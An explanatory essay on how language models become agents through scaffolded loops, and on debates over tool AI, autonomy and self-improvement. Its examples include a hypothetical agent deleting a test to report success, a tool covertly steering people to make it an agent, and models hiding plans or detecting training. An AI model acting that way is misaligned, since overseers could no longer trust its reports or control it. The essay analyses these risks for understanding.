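# Whether text-only language models can act autonomously and improve themselves, and what separates a chat interface from an agent

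## What a language model, a chat interface and an agent are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Most people use one through a chat interface, a program that shows the model's reply and then waits for a person to write the next message. The same model can also run inside an agent, where software reads parts of the model's output as commands, carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. This often happens many times before a person writes anything. The software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and control code) is called the scaffold, or harness.

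People disagree about whether such an agent is really autonomous and whether it can improve itself. Autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues a goal through many steps without a person choosing or approving them. "Self-improvement" is a looser term, used for at least four different things. Both questions are easier to discuss once it is clear how an agent works.

### Predicting the next token

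A model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes a list of six integers and which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". More exactly, given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

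θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again on n + 1 tokens, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit, called the context window, covers both the input and the model's response. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, which are set during training, so a model that has answered a million questions has the same weights it had before the first one.

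A model therefore keeps nothing between calls. Each prompt starts, as Willison puts it, from "the same blank slate". A chat program seems to remember the conversation because it stores the messages and sends all of them again with each new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, notes that programmers can write the model's "earlier replies" themselves. The model receives real and invented replies alike as tokens in the input, and has no record of its own to compare them with.

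Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers, so that the programmer sends only what is new. The stored thread expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carries some material from call to call in an encrypted form that its users can't read, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Some of what software hands back to the model is therefore not text that a person could read, but in both cases something outside the model stores the material.

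A text-only model is one whose inputs and outputs are all text, with no images, sound or motor control. The restriction is looser than it sounds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts computer code, mathematics, chess moves and simple melodies among the things that text can express. A shell command, the kind of typed instruction that lists a folder or deletes a file, is a line of text. So is a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that other software reads as an instruction and carries out. (Many current models also accept images, which enter the model as yet more tokens. Neither the chat program nor the agent loop depends on them.)

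### How a chat program takes turns

Nothing in next-token prediction produces a conversation by itself. A chat program gets one by laying out the exchange like the script of a play, with a label before each speaker's lines, and stopping right after the model's label. The likeliest continuation is then a reply. Developers also train their models on the particular layout. OpenAI (2025), documenting the layout for its gpt-oss models, warns that the models will not work correctly without it. (The gpt-oss models are open-weight: OpenAI has published the weights, so anyone can run or alter them.)

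In the gpt-oss layout, a finished answer ends with a special token, and the software stops generating when that token appears. The chat program displays the answer and waits for the person's next message. The model does no computation during that time, and if the person never replies, nothing further happens.

The layout has a second stopping token, which the model produces at the end of a tool call, and most of the difference between a chat interface and an agent depends on it. Generation stops there, as it does after an answer, and the surrounding software determines what happens next. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call is a line of text that names a function, and it has no effect unless software acts on it.

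### The agent loop

An agent loop is a program that does pick it up. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
text = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat:
    output = model(text)          # a thought, then an action or a final reply
    text = text + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output             # control goes back to the person
    observation = run(tool call)  # ordinary software does this part
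    text = text + observation
```

Real scaffolds add features such as memory, triggers that start a run and permissions that restrict it, but working products still use the same basic cycle. Bolin describes it at the centre of Codex, which queries the model, runs any tool call, appends the output and queries again until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

The pattern of thought, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose title joins "reasoning" and "acting". In *ReAct*, a model can produce an action, which goes to outside software that returns an observation, or a thought, which is free text that no software executes. A thought is only added to the text from which the model makes its next prediction. In the paper's notation, thoughts expand the set of possible actions A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language, and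 a thought âₜ changes the context cₜ to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), with no observation added.

The main ReAct experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with its weights frozen and a handful of worked examples in the prompt. For factual questions, the model could issue commands to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, which was better than acting without written thoughts (25.7%) but worse than reasoning alone, without access to Wikipedia (29.4%). On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim, ReAct did better than reasoning alone, 60.9% to 56.3%.

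Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of the failures in ReAct. ReAct's observations kept the model tied to what Wikipedia contained. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone. One frequent error, which the loop introduced, was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

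The paper's largest gains came in ALFWorld, a household game played through text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning (training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well) by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld and 10 in WebShop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the interleaved thoughts explain such gains. Based on its experiments, it attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupted that performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts gave the models of that period an ability to plan, but it doesn't affect the loop itself, which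 runs whether or not the thoughts help.

This loop is still in use. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built *mini-swe-agent*, a coding agent with a core of about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is a shell, and each step adds to one running text. The same team maintains SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and uses this agent to compare language models on equal terms, describing the set-up as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". With Gemini 3 Pro as its model, the agent resolved 74% of the 500 issues in a human-vetted version of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro also accepts images, but in this set-up it worked through text, issuing commands and receiving the terminal output.

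Because the model is stateless, the software sends the entire text again at every step. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the total sent is k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2, so 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each mean sending about 5 million tokens for a history of 100,000. Bolin acknowledges that this growth is quadratic. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier calculations for text that has not changed, which is why Codex generally adds to the end of the text and leaves the beginning unchanged. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model works from what that version preserves.

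### One failing test, twice

Suppose someone wants a bug fixed in a small Python project. A function that is supposed to compute medians sorts the list and returns the item in the middle. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, and an automated test fails.

In a chat interface, the person describes the problem and the model suggests running the tests. The person then runs them and pastes in the report. In an agent loop, the person types "make the tests pass" and leaves. Suppose the model's first repair averages two neighbouring items for every list, which fixes lists of even length but breaks lists of odd length.

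| What the model writes | In the chat | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A command that runs the tests | The person runs it and pastes the report | The scaffold runs it and appends the report |
| A request to see the function | The person opens the file and pastes the code | The scaffold reads the file and appends the code |
| A first repair | The person saves it, reruns the tests and pastes the new failure | The scaffold saves it, reruns the tests and appends the new failure |
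| A second repair, with separate cases for odd and even lengths | The person saves it, reruns the tests and pastes the result: all pass | The scaffold saves it, reruns the tests and appends the result: all pass |
| A closing message | The person reads it | The person reads it |

*The Tool Use Loop*, a programmer's walkthrough of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes much the same sequence of reading, editing, testing and editing again.

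The left-hand column is the same for both arrangements. The model has the same weights and context window, and it still predicts one token at a time and keeps nothing between calls. The text it receives is also nearly the same, because an error message has the same wording whether a person or a program copies it. Software now does the copying that a person previously did in four rounds, so the run goes at the speed of the software and continues whether or not the person is at the desk.

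The person in the chat not only copied text but also saw each command before it ran and could have refused it. If the second repair had "fixed" the problem by deleting the test, a person pasting it into the file might well have noticed, while the bare loop would have saved it and reported success. The person also decided when to stop, whereas the loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call or when it reaches a limit imposed by the scaffold. The loop automates the copying but leaves out the person's judgement. Scaffold designers can restore that judgement by making the software wait for approval before each command, but then a person has to be present.

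Both columns use the same weights, but some of what looks like the loop's contribution comes from earlier training. Anthropic has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with particular tools, such as the shell and the file editor, and reports that they call those tools more reliably than equivalent custom ones. A model trained only to converse might do worse in the loop than this example suggests.

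Products also mix features of chat interfaces and agents. When a model in a chat interface searches the web, Anthropic's servers may run several searches and feed each result back to the model before the person sees a reply. This is a small agent loop within one chat turn. Codex is generally called an agent, yet it ends each turn with a message and returns control to its user, as a chat interface does. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a given system does between two human messages, and who or what checks that work.

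### Four things that people call self-improvement

The agent that repaired the median function might do better on the next bug for several reasons, which differ mainly in how long the gain lasts.

Current models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and this often gives a better answer. The improvement applies only to that problem. OpenAI's instructions for gpt-oss tell programmers to keep the reasoning in the text while tool calls are under way, because the model needs it to continue, and to remove it once the model has given its final answer. In a new conversation, the model starts from the same weights with none of that reasoning in its input.

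An agent with access to files can save notes, such as the command needed to run a project's tests, and the scaffold can add them to the model's input in later runs. Saving a note doesn't change the model's weights, so the note helps only while the file exists and the scaffold includes it in the input.

An agent might also change its scaffold, for example by writing itself a tool that runs only the tests affected by an edit, or by rewriting the standing instructions that open every run. Such a change affects every later run until somebody undoes it, which is usually easy.

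Last, someone (or the system itself) might change the weights by training the model further on the agent's own successful work. The change then applies to every later call and takes up no room in the context window. Yao and colleagues did a version of this in 2022, training smaller PaLM models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers. On HotpotQA, the trained model with 8 billion weights did better than the 62-billion-weight model did with any prompting method they tried. The model had produced the runs, but the researchers selected them and carried out the training.

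Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, offer a notation that keeps these apart. An agent at time t is a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the weights and Σₜ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. A separate temporary state Xₜ holds the work in progress and usually disappears when the task ends. Longer thought changes only Xₜ. Saved notes change m, a rewritten scaffold changes p, T or g, and training changes θ. Ren and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for lasting changes to θ or Σ that the agent's own activity brings about. This excludes longer thought but includes saved notes, since they count memory as part of the scaffold. That definition seems right, provided the change also raises later performance, because a note can last for years and be wrong. Notes still deserve separate treatment because they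 change what the model reads but leave the weights and the rest of the scaffold unchanged.

Self-improvement is recursive only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. An agent that builds itself a faster test tool has improved itself if it then fixes more bugs. For that improvement to be recursive, the agent must also have become better at building tools for itself, rewriting its instructions, or whatever else produced the first gain. An agent could keep getting better at fixing bugs for a long time without meeting that condition.

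Ren and colleagues trace the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1966 that machines able to design more capable successors could set off an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but he offered no algorithm. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and weed out unproductive rules, so a person was still supplying the judgement, much as in the chat with the failing test.

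People who accept these mechanics still disagree about whether a model that reads and writes only text can perceive and act well enough to pursue a goal through many steps on its own. They also disagree about which parts of the move from chat window to agent produce that autonomy, and whether a chat window actually prevents a capable model from acting. Finally, they disagree about whether such a system can make lasting improvements to its own scaffold or weights, and whether each improvement would make the next one easier.

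## The view that a text model is a tool and people do the acting

On one view, a language model produces text, and the people who read it take any actions that follow. This view is older than today's chatbots. Its early defenders were thinking of machines far more capable than any that existed then, and they cared about it mostly for safety, because a machine that only answers questions seems much less dangerous than one that acts.

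### Reporting a plan and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A forum thread reproduces that part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

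In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent share their first step: both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out the action. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, quotes a version that Karnofsky had written as a program. Simplified, it looks like this:

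```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = utility(outcome)
report(the action with the highest score)
```

Replacing `report` with `execute` turns the tool into an agent. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers who can separate the two steps can leave out execution. He saw no reason to expect the reporting step to mislead, since it doesn't maximise anything, and he thought it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. He expected very capable AI to work this way by default, as nearly all software already did.

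Some people had told Karnofsky that a machine able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent. He replied that a tool could be part of an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a new tool. He added that software capable of that kind of self-improvement could probably also serve as a powerful tool.

### A predictor and the characters it writes

Karnofsky's program still has a utility function, supplied by the user. A language model fresh from its first stage of training doesn't have even that. In this stage, called pretraining, software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

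L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

over a fixed collection of text. The loss at each position depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's own output never enters the text at this stage, so a prediction can't earn a better score by making later text easier to predict.

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, some AI safety researchers described language models as simulators and the characters in their text as simulacra. One set of weights can continue a story about a smuggler and a customs officer and write plans for both, just as the laws of physics govern both players in a chess match without favouring either. The smuggler has an aim within the story, but that aim disappears if the scene changes. A model doesn't gain stronger aims by getting better at prediction, since accurately predicting a poor chess player means writing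 poor moves.

For a model that has only been pretrained, this description fits better than "tool" or "oracle" (the usual name for a machine that answers questions). Given a question, it may continue with a correct answer, the wrong answer a typical forum user would give, or five more questions.

Critics have objected that the word "simulator" suggests too much about what happens inside the model. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right would have to factor each product to predict the next number. Predicting text can therefore be harder than writing it, and a perfect predictor wouldn't work by repeating the writer's steps. Other critics point out that what training produces is an empirical question, so renaming the model can't answer it. Neither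 objection contradicts the narrower claim that the text can contain a goal-directed character without the weights favouring that character's goal.

Further training is a bigger problem for the simulator account. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. A common version applies a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original predictor p. The best possible result under that rule is

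π*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the score of reply y to prompt x. With β = 1, this has the form of Bayes' rule: the model still predicts, but as if it had also learned that the reply is a good one. With β = 0.001, a value from an early published training run, the same evidence counts a thousand times over, and replies with slightly higher scores crowd out the rest. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the formula is only a guide. Still, "it only predicts text" describes today's chat models much less well than it describes their pretrained ancestors.

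### A predictor built to have no aims

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks a machine can predict without having aims, but he doesn't think current language models are examples. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a model which learns to continue human text learns to imitate people, who have goals, including staying alive, and that reinforcement learning adds further goals. They propose a different kind of system, called Scientist AI.

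Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another. A program that learns to sort images by maximising the likelihood of the correct labels has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers arbitrarily give one label double weight. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency needs all three. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

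The proposed system has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns a probability. Ideally, that probability is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

where D is the data and T ranges over the theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data, and exponentially less for each additional bit needed to state it. For any question, the sum has a single value, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. A real system would only approximate that value. To keep a forecast from bringing about the event it forecasts, users could also ask about a hypothetical world in which the forecast has no influence.

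In July 2026 the programme published a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They would record most sources in the training data as "someone claimed x" rather than as "x". Training would then depend only on this fixed dataset and a prior, never on what happened after anyone used a prediction, a property they call consequence invariance. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it were too far above those from giving no answer.

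They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite this guardrail. To get past it, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument assumes that such predictors are rare among the possible starting points for training, and nothing in training rewards moving towards them.

This result is about a design, and the paper sets requirements for relabelling the data but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique, argues that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and it questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model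 itself.

One experiment from the programme gives some reason for that worry. The 2025 design calls for a system with no built-in awareness of its own situation. LawZero researchers took existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, masked or added noise to their internal activations at one sentence, and asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use masking during training but not afterwards, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is in training. However, they tested ordinary language models, and a Scientist AI might differ.

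### The shared argument and the replies to it

These writers were discussing different machines, and none of them states the following argument in full. Combined and applied to today's language models, their points give the case for treating such a model as a tool:

1. The model only predicts text, so it has no aims of its own.
2. It keeps no state between calls, so it can't pursue an aim over time.
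3. A person decides what to do with the text, so any action is the person's.

The reply to the claim that a model only predicts text is that a simulated agent can act as well as a real one. If the text describes a programmer determined to make a test pass, the likeliest continuation may be a command that deletes the test. A scaffold that runs the command will delete the test whether the aim belonged to the model's weights or to a character. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models with no training beyond text prediction. Software can put a goal in the prompt and, at each turn, sample what a person with that goal would probably have written. The ReAct experiments worked in much this way. Comparing the model to the laws of physics doesn't rebut this point, because people obey those laws too and still act.

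An aim can produce actions whether it comes from the prompt or from training, but its source matters for safety because it affects how easily people can redirect the system. Changing the prompt removes an aim that comes only from the prompt, while an aim that training has put into the weights can appear under many prompts.

**The model keeps no state.** This is true of the weights, but an agent's scaffold supplies the missing state as text. Even an ideal oracle becomes part of an agent this way. Let Q be a perfectly honest predictor, hₜ the history so far and oₜ the observation that follows an action. A short program can then repeat two steps:

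aₜ = the action a with the highest Q(goal reached | a, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Q keeps no memory between questions and has no preference about the answers, yet the program as a whole selects actions for their results and adjusts when they fail. It is Karnofsky's program with `execute` in the last line and a growing set of data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn their system into an agent in much this way, intentionally or not. The 2026 safety case covers only the predictor, and LawZero states that it doesn't by itself establish the safety of larger agents built on the predictor.

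An oracle doesn't become an agent when somebody acts on its answers, though some people extend this objection to claim that it is then as much an agent as anything else. An agent's output depends on what the output will bring about. Self-fulfilling forecasts aside, an honest oracle gives the same answer whatever the listener intends to do with it, just as a weather forecast is the same whether or not someone plans to take an umbrella.

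This program also differs in practice from the agents now in use. One readable line in the program makes the choice, and people can inspect or restrict that line. Bengio and colleagues want any agency to sit in auditable code for this reason. In an ordinary agent loop, the model writes the action itself, so much of the choice is made inside the weights, where there is no such line to inspect or restrict.

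**A person decides what to do with the text.** Yudkowsky's 2012 reply is mostly about this premise. His first doubt was whether the person could judge the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move is a search through billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

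Requiring plans that people can understand, the obvious fix, makes the program select explanations for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a forum commenter, a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

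The example doesn't refute the design Karnofsky described, because in that design the report follows a fixed procedure and isn't scored on the reader's reaction. He made this explicit in the discussion under Yudkowsky's reply, using AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. He suggested computing AIXI's best plan, printing it by a fixed method and letting people examine it before they carried out any of it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know what AIXI's internal representations referred to, so a simple printing routine wouldn't make its reasoning readable. Language models do write their plans in ordinary words, but a model's explanation of a plan is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the plan.

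Reinforcement learning from human ratings has made the disease example more relevant than it was in 2012, because it rewards replies for their effect on the people who rate them. Bengio and colleagues identify this as one source of goals that nobody specified. A chat model trained this way is closer than Google Maps to what Yudkowsky worried about.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software would continue to require human approval. Computers reallocate memory without permission, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Human approval often takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* extends this point into an economic argument that agents will outcompete tools. People may also carry out a model's suggestions without much thought, in which case their approval counts for less. Yudkowsky wrote that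 he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

### Which premises are about the weights

Only the claim about prediction is wholly about the weights. It is close to true after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The claim about state is true of the weights between calls, but false of any system that stores text and feeds it back to the model, including an ordinary chat program. The claim that people do the acting is about the system around the weights. It is true when someone pastes each command from a chat into a terminal, but false when a loop runs the same commands unattended.

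Whether people do the acting therefore depends on how the software is set up, and the same model can be a tool in one program and part of an agent in another. Karnofsky's own proposal allows for a gradual move from tool to agent. He suggested that people could let a tool skip particular steps of human review as it proved reliable at proposing what data to collect.

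## The view that text and a loop are enough for autonomy and self-improvement

Karnofsky left people free to decide how far a tool should move towards agency. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, expects competition to leave them little choice but to favour agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents are worth more to their users, and that a system that can choose what to compute and what to learn from becomes more intelligent than one that can't.

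Neither reason is specific to text, but other writers argue that a language model can play the part of an agent, that plain sentences can hold the agent's goals and memory, and that a model in a loop can in principle carry out any computation. None of these writers makes the whole case, and some would dislike the conclusion.

### Why agents might displace tools

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If human approval takes up a fraction h of the time per decision, faster software can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system, so faster software can at most double the system's speed. The person's share of the time also grows as the software gets faster. Suppose the software takes nine seconds and the person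 takes one. If the software becomes ten times faster, the person's share rises from a tenth of the total time to more than half.

Human checks can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the rules are fixed and a bad move can lose only a game. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents elsewhere, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

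The argument about intelligence starts with the claim that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. The claim is true, but training may not find that agent, and Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train.

The examples are more persuasive. Suppose a system must find a cut-off point between 0 and 1, to within an error ε, and can learn whether any given point lies above or below it. It needs roughly 1/ε points if they are chosen at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it chooses each one itself, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. For an error of 0.001, that means about 10 points instead of 1,000. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman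 level.

Gwern uses "action" very broadly, though, to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to weigh most heavily and the choice of training data, learning rate and network design. A classifier that selects its own training images may learn faster but still do nothing until someone gives it an image. This half of the essay supports self-improvement more than autonomy because it lists choices a system could make about its own training.

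Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend that it be turned into an agent. Suppose a very capable tool has to find the best plan for some goal, using whatever its owner controls. That includes the tool itself, which is perhaps the most powerful resource available. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan needn't state this openly. It could include copying the tool's software into another design, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

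One commenter objected that a tool told to do some finite job and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent. The reply was that stopping after delivering a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. The same commenter pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. That is true of Google Maps because it searches only over routes. Armstrong's argument depends on a tool that searches over plans of every kind, including plans about itself, and the discussion left open how far it applies to real systems. People have been turning language models into agents without a model proposing it.

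### Playing an agent in text

*Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, August 2020), written when GPT-3 was new, sketched how a text-only model might become an agent. Given a goal such as acquiring paperclips, software prompts the model to list the available actions and estimate how much reward each sequence of actions would bring. The software compares many possible futures this way and picks the action with the best expected result. The model then breaks a broad action, such as finding the cheapest paperclips, into smaller steps and translates them into code or shell commands. The agent's memory is a written summary that the model updates and prunes.

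This is close to Karnofsky's program with `execute` in the last line, except that the language model supplies the actions, the predictions and the scores. Gao called it a thought experiment because GPT-3 wasn't good enough at predicting what would happen in the world. The proposal depended on larger models getting much better at this.

Eric Drexler discussed the same ability in *Role Architectures* (2023). He thinks language models refute the old assumption that a highly intelligent system must have goals. Like the researchers who called models simulators, he attributes goals to the characters a model plays, but he thinks a model playing such a character can itself become an agent. Some of those characters deceive or seek power, and the training text includes many stories about AI systems that try to take over the world.

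Drexler would split a large task into limited roles instead of giving it to a single autonomous agent. Models would propose plans, criticise them and carry them out in small steps, while people would choose among the plans. Roles are easy to add, because many differ only in their prompts. A long-term plan doesn't require a long-lived agent, since writing the plan is a short task. Drexler agrees that text and some surrounding software can produce an agent, but argues that people can get the benefits of a capable model without accepting an autonomous one.

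In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that agents built this way are safer than the alternatives. Their "language agent" has a language model at its centre and one or more files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The scaffold determines what each kind of sentence does. For example, it adds observations to the file of beliefs and prompts the model for a plan based on the beliefs and desires.

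Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were language agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing record of what it had observed. The model rated the importance of these memories, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise as things happened. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading neighbours to vote for him. Their argument requires only that Sam behaves as though he had beliefs and desires, whether or not he really has them.

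Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are safer because people can write their goals in English and read their plans. In an earlier experiment, a reinforcement learning system was supposed to win a boat race but got points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets. A language agent told to win the race would have no reason to do that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an existing estimate that advanced AI, if developed, has about a 10% chance of escaping human control with catastrophic results. They reduce this to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much they think language agents help. The size of each reduction is their own judgement, so the calculation mostly shows how much weight they put on readable goals.

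Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to doubt that the model inside the agent would write plans that secretly serve goals of its own. Nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, so it wouldn't know how to steer one. Its weights also don't change during use, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

The main objection in the comments was that a capable model would work out that it was running inside an agent. An agent that solves hard problems has to learn from its own attempts, and what it learns must end up in either the weights or the prompt. If a prompt lists three failed approaches, and they are exactly the three the model would have tried first, the model could infer that it's running in a loop with earlier copies of itself. It also wouldn't need to store a secret plan if it could arrive at the same plan again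 from each new prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that a model gets prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and would struggle to tell which came from an agent. They responded to the suggestion that developers would train special models for agents by saying that this would be a different kind of system from the one they were defending.

The objection has held up better on this point. Developers now train models on successful runs with particular tools, and the prompt normally lists the tools, so current agents do give the model information about its situation. Codex also carries some material between calls in a form its users can't read. A goal written in a file is still easier to inspect and change than one in the weights, but it only partly determines how the agent behaves.

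### A language model as a general-purpose computer

The view also depends on the loop being able to do whatever computing an agent requires, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it can. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many different inputs. If it always picks the most likely token, the model by itself is a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can check, for example, whether the brackets match in texts of every length.

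A Turing machine avoids this limit by having an endless tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules. In state q, reading symbol σ, it looks up

f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′)

then writes σ′, moves one square left or right according to m, and enters state q′. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if the tape contains a description of it. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, it can therefore run any algorithm, given enough time and tape.

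Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a language model can imitate a universal Turing machine without changes to its weights if software connects it to an external memory. He used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B and a known machine of this kind with 15 states and two symbols.

The memory is a list of named entries. Numbered entries hold the squares of the tape, and an entry called `i` holds the current position. Fifteen more entries, A to O, hold a prompt for each state, and `op` holds the prompt to run next. Put into plain words, the prompt for state A ends like this:

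```
result = "write 0, move right, go to B"
if the current symbol is 1:
    result = "write 1, move right, go to A"
give the result
```

The computer then repeats one cycle:

1. Software takes the prompt in `op` and fills in the symbol at the current position.
2. The model replies with a line of instructions.
3. A simple pattern-matching program carries them out. It writes the symbol, adds 1 to `i` or subtracts 1 from it, and puts the next state's prompt in `op`.
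4. The cycle ends when `op` contains the word "halt".

If the machine is in state A at square 42 and reads 0, the model's reply leaves 0 in entry 42, changes `i` to 43 and loads the prompt for state B.

The proof is short because the model only ever receives one of the 15 prompts with a 0 or a 1 filled in. State F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 distinct cases instead of 30. Schuurmans ran all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model replied correctly each time. Every correct reply keeps the memory matched to the machine's tape, so these 29 checks cover runs of any length.

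A sceptic might argue that the surrounding software, not the model, does most of the computation. Schuurmans restricted that software to operations a finite automaton can perform, but Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) conceded in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that relying on it weakened the result. Their new construction used the text itself as memory. At each step, the model reads two symbols near the front of a long string, its reply is added to the end, and the reading position moves forward by one. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. Gemini 1.5 Pro also accepts images, but these rules were entirely text. Chat software doesn't normally read long text in this order, so the construction still needs a special loop.

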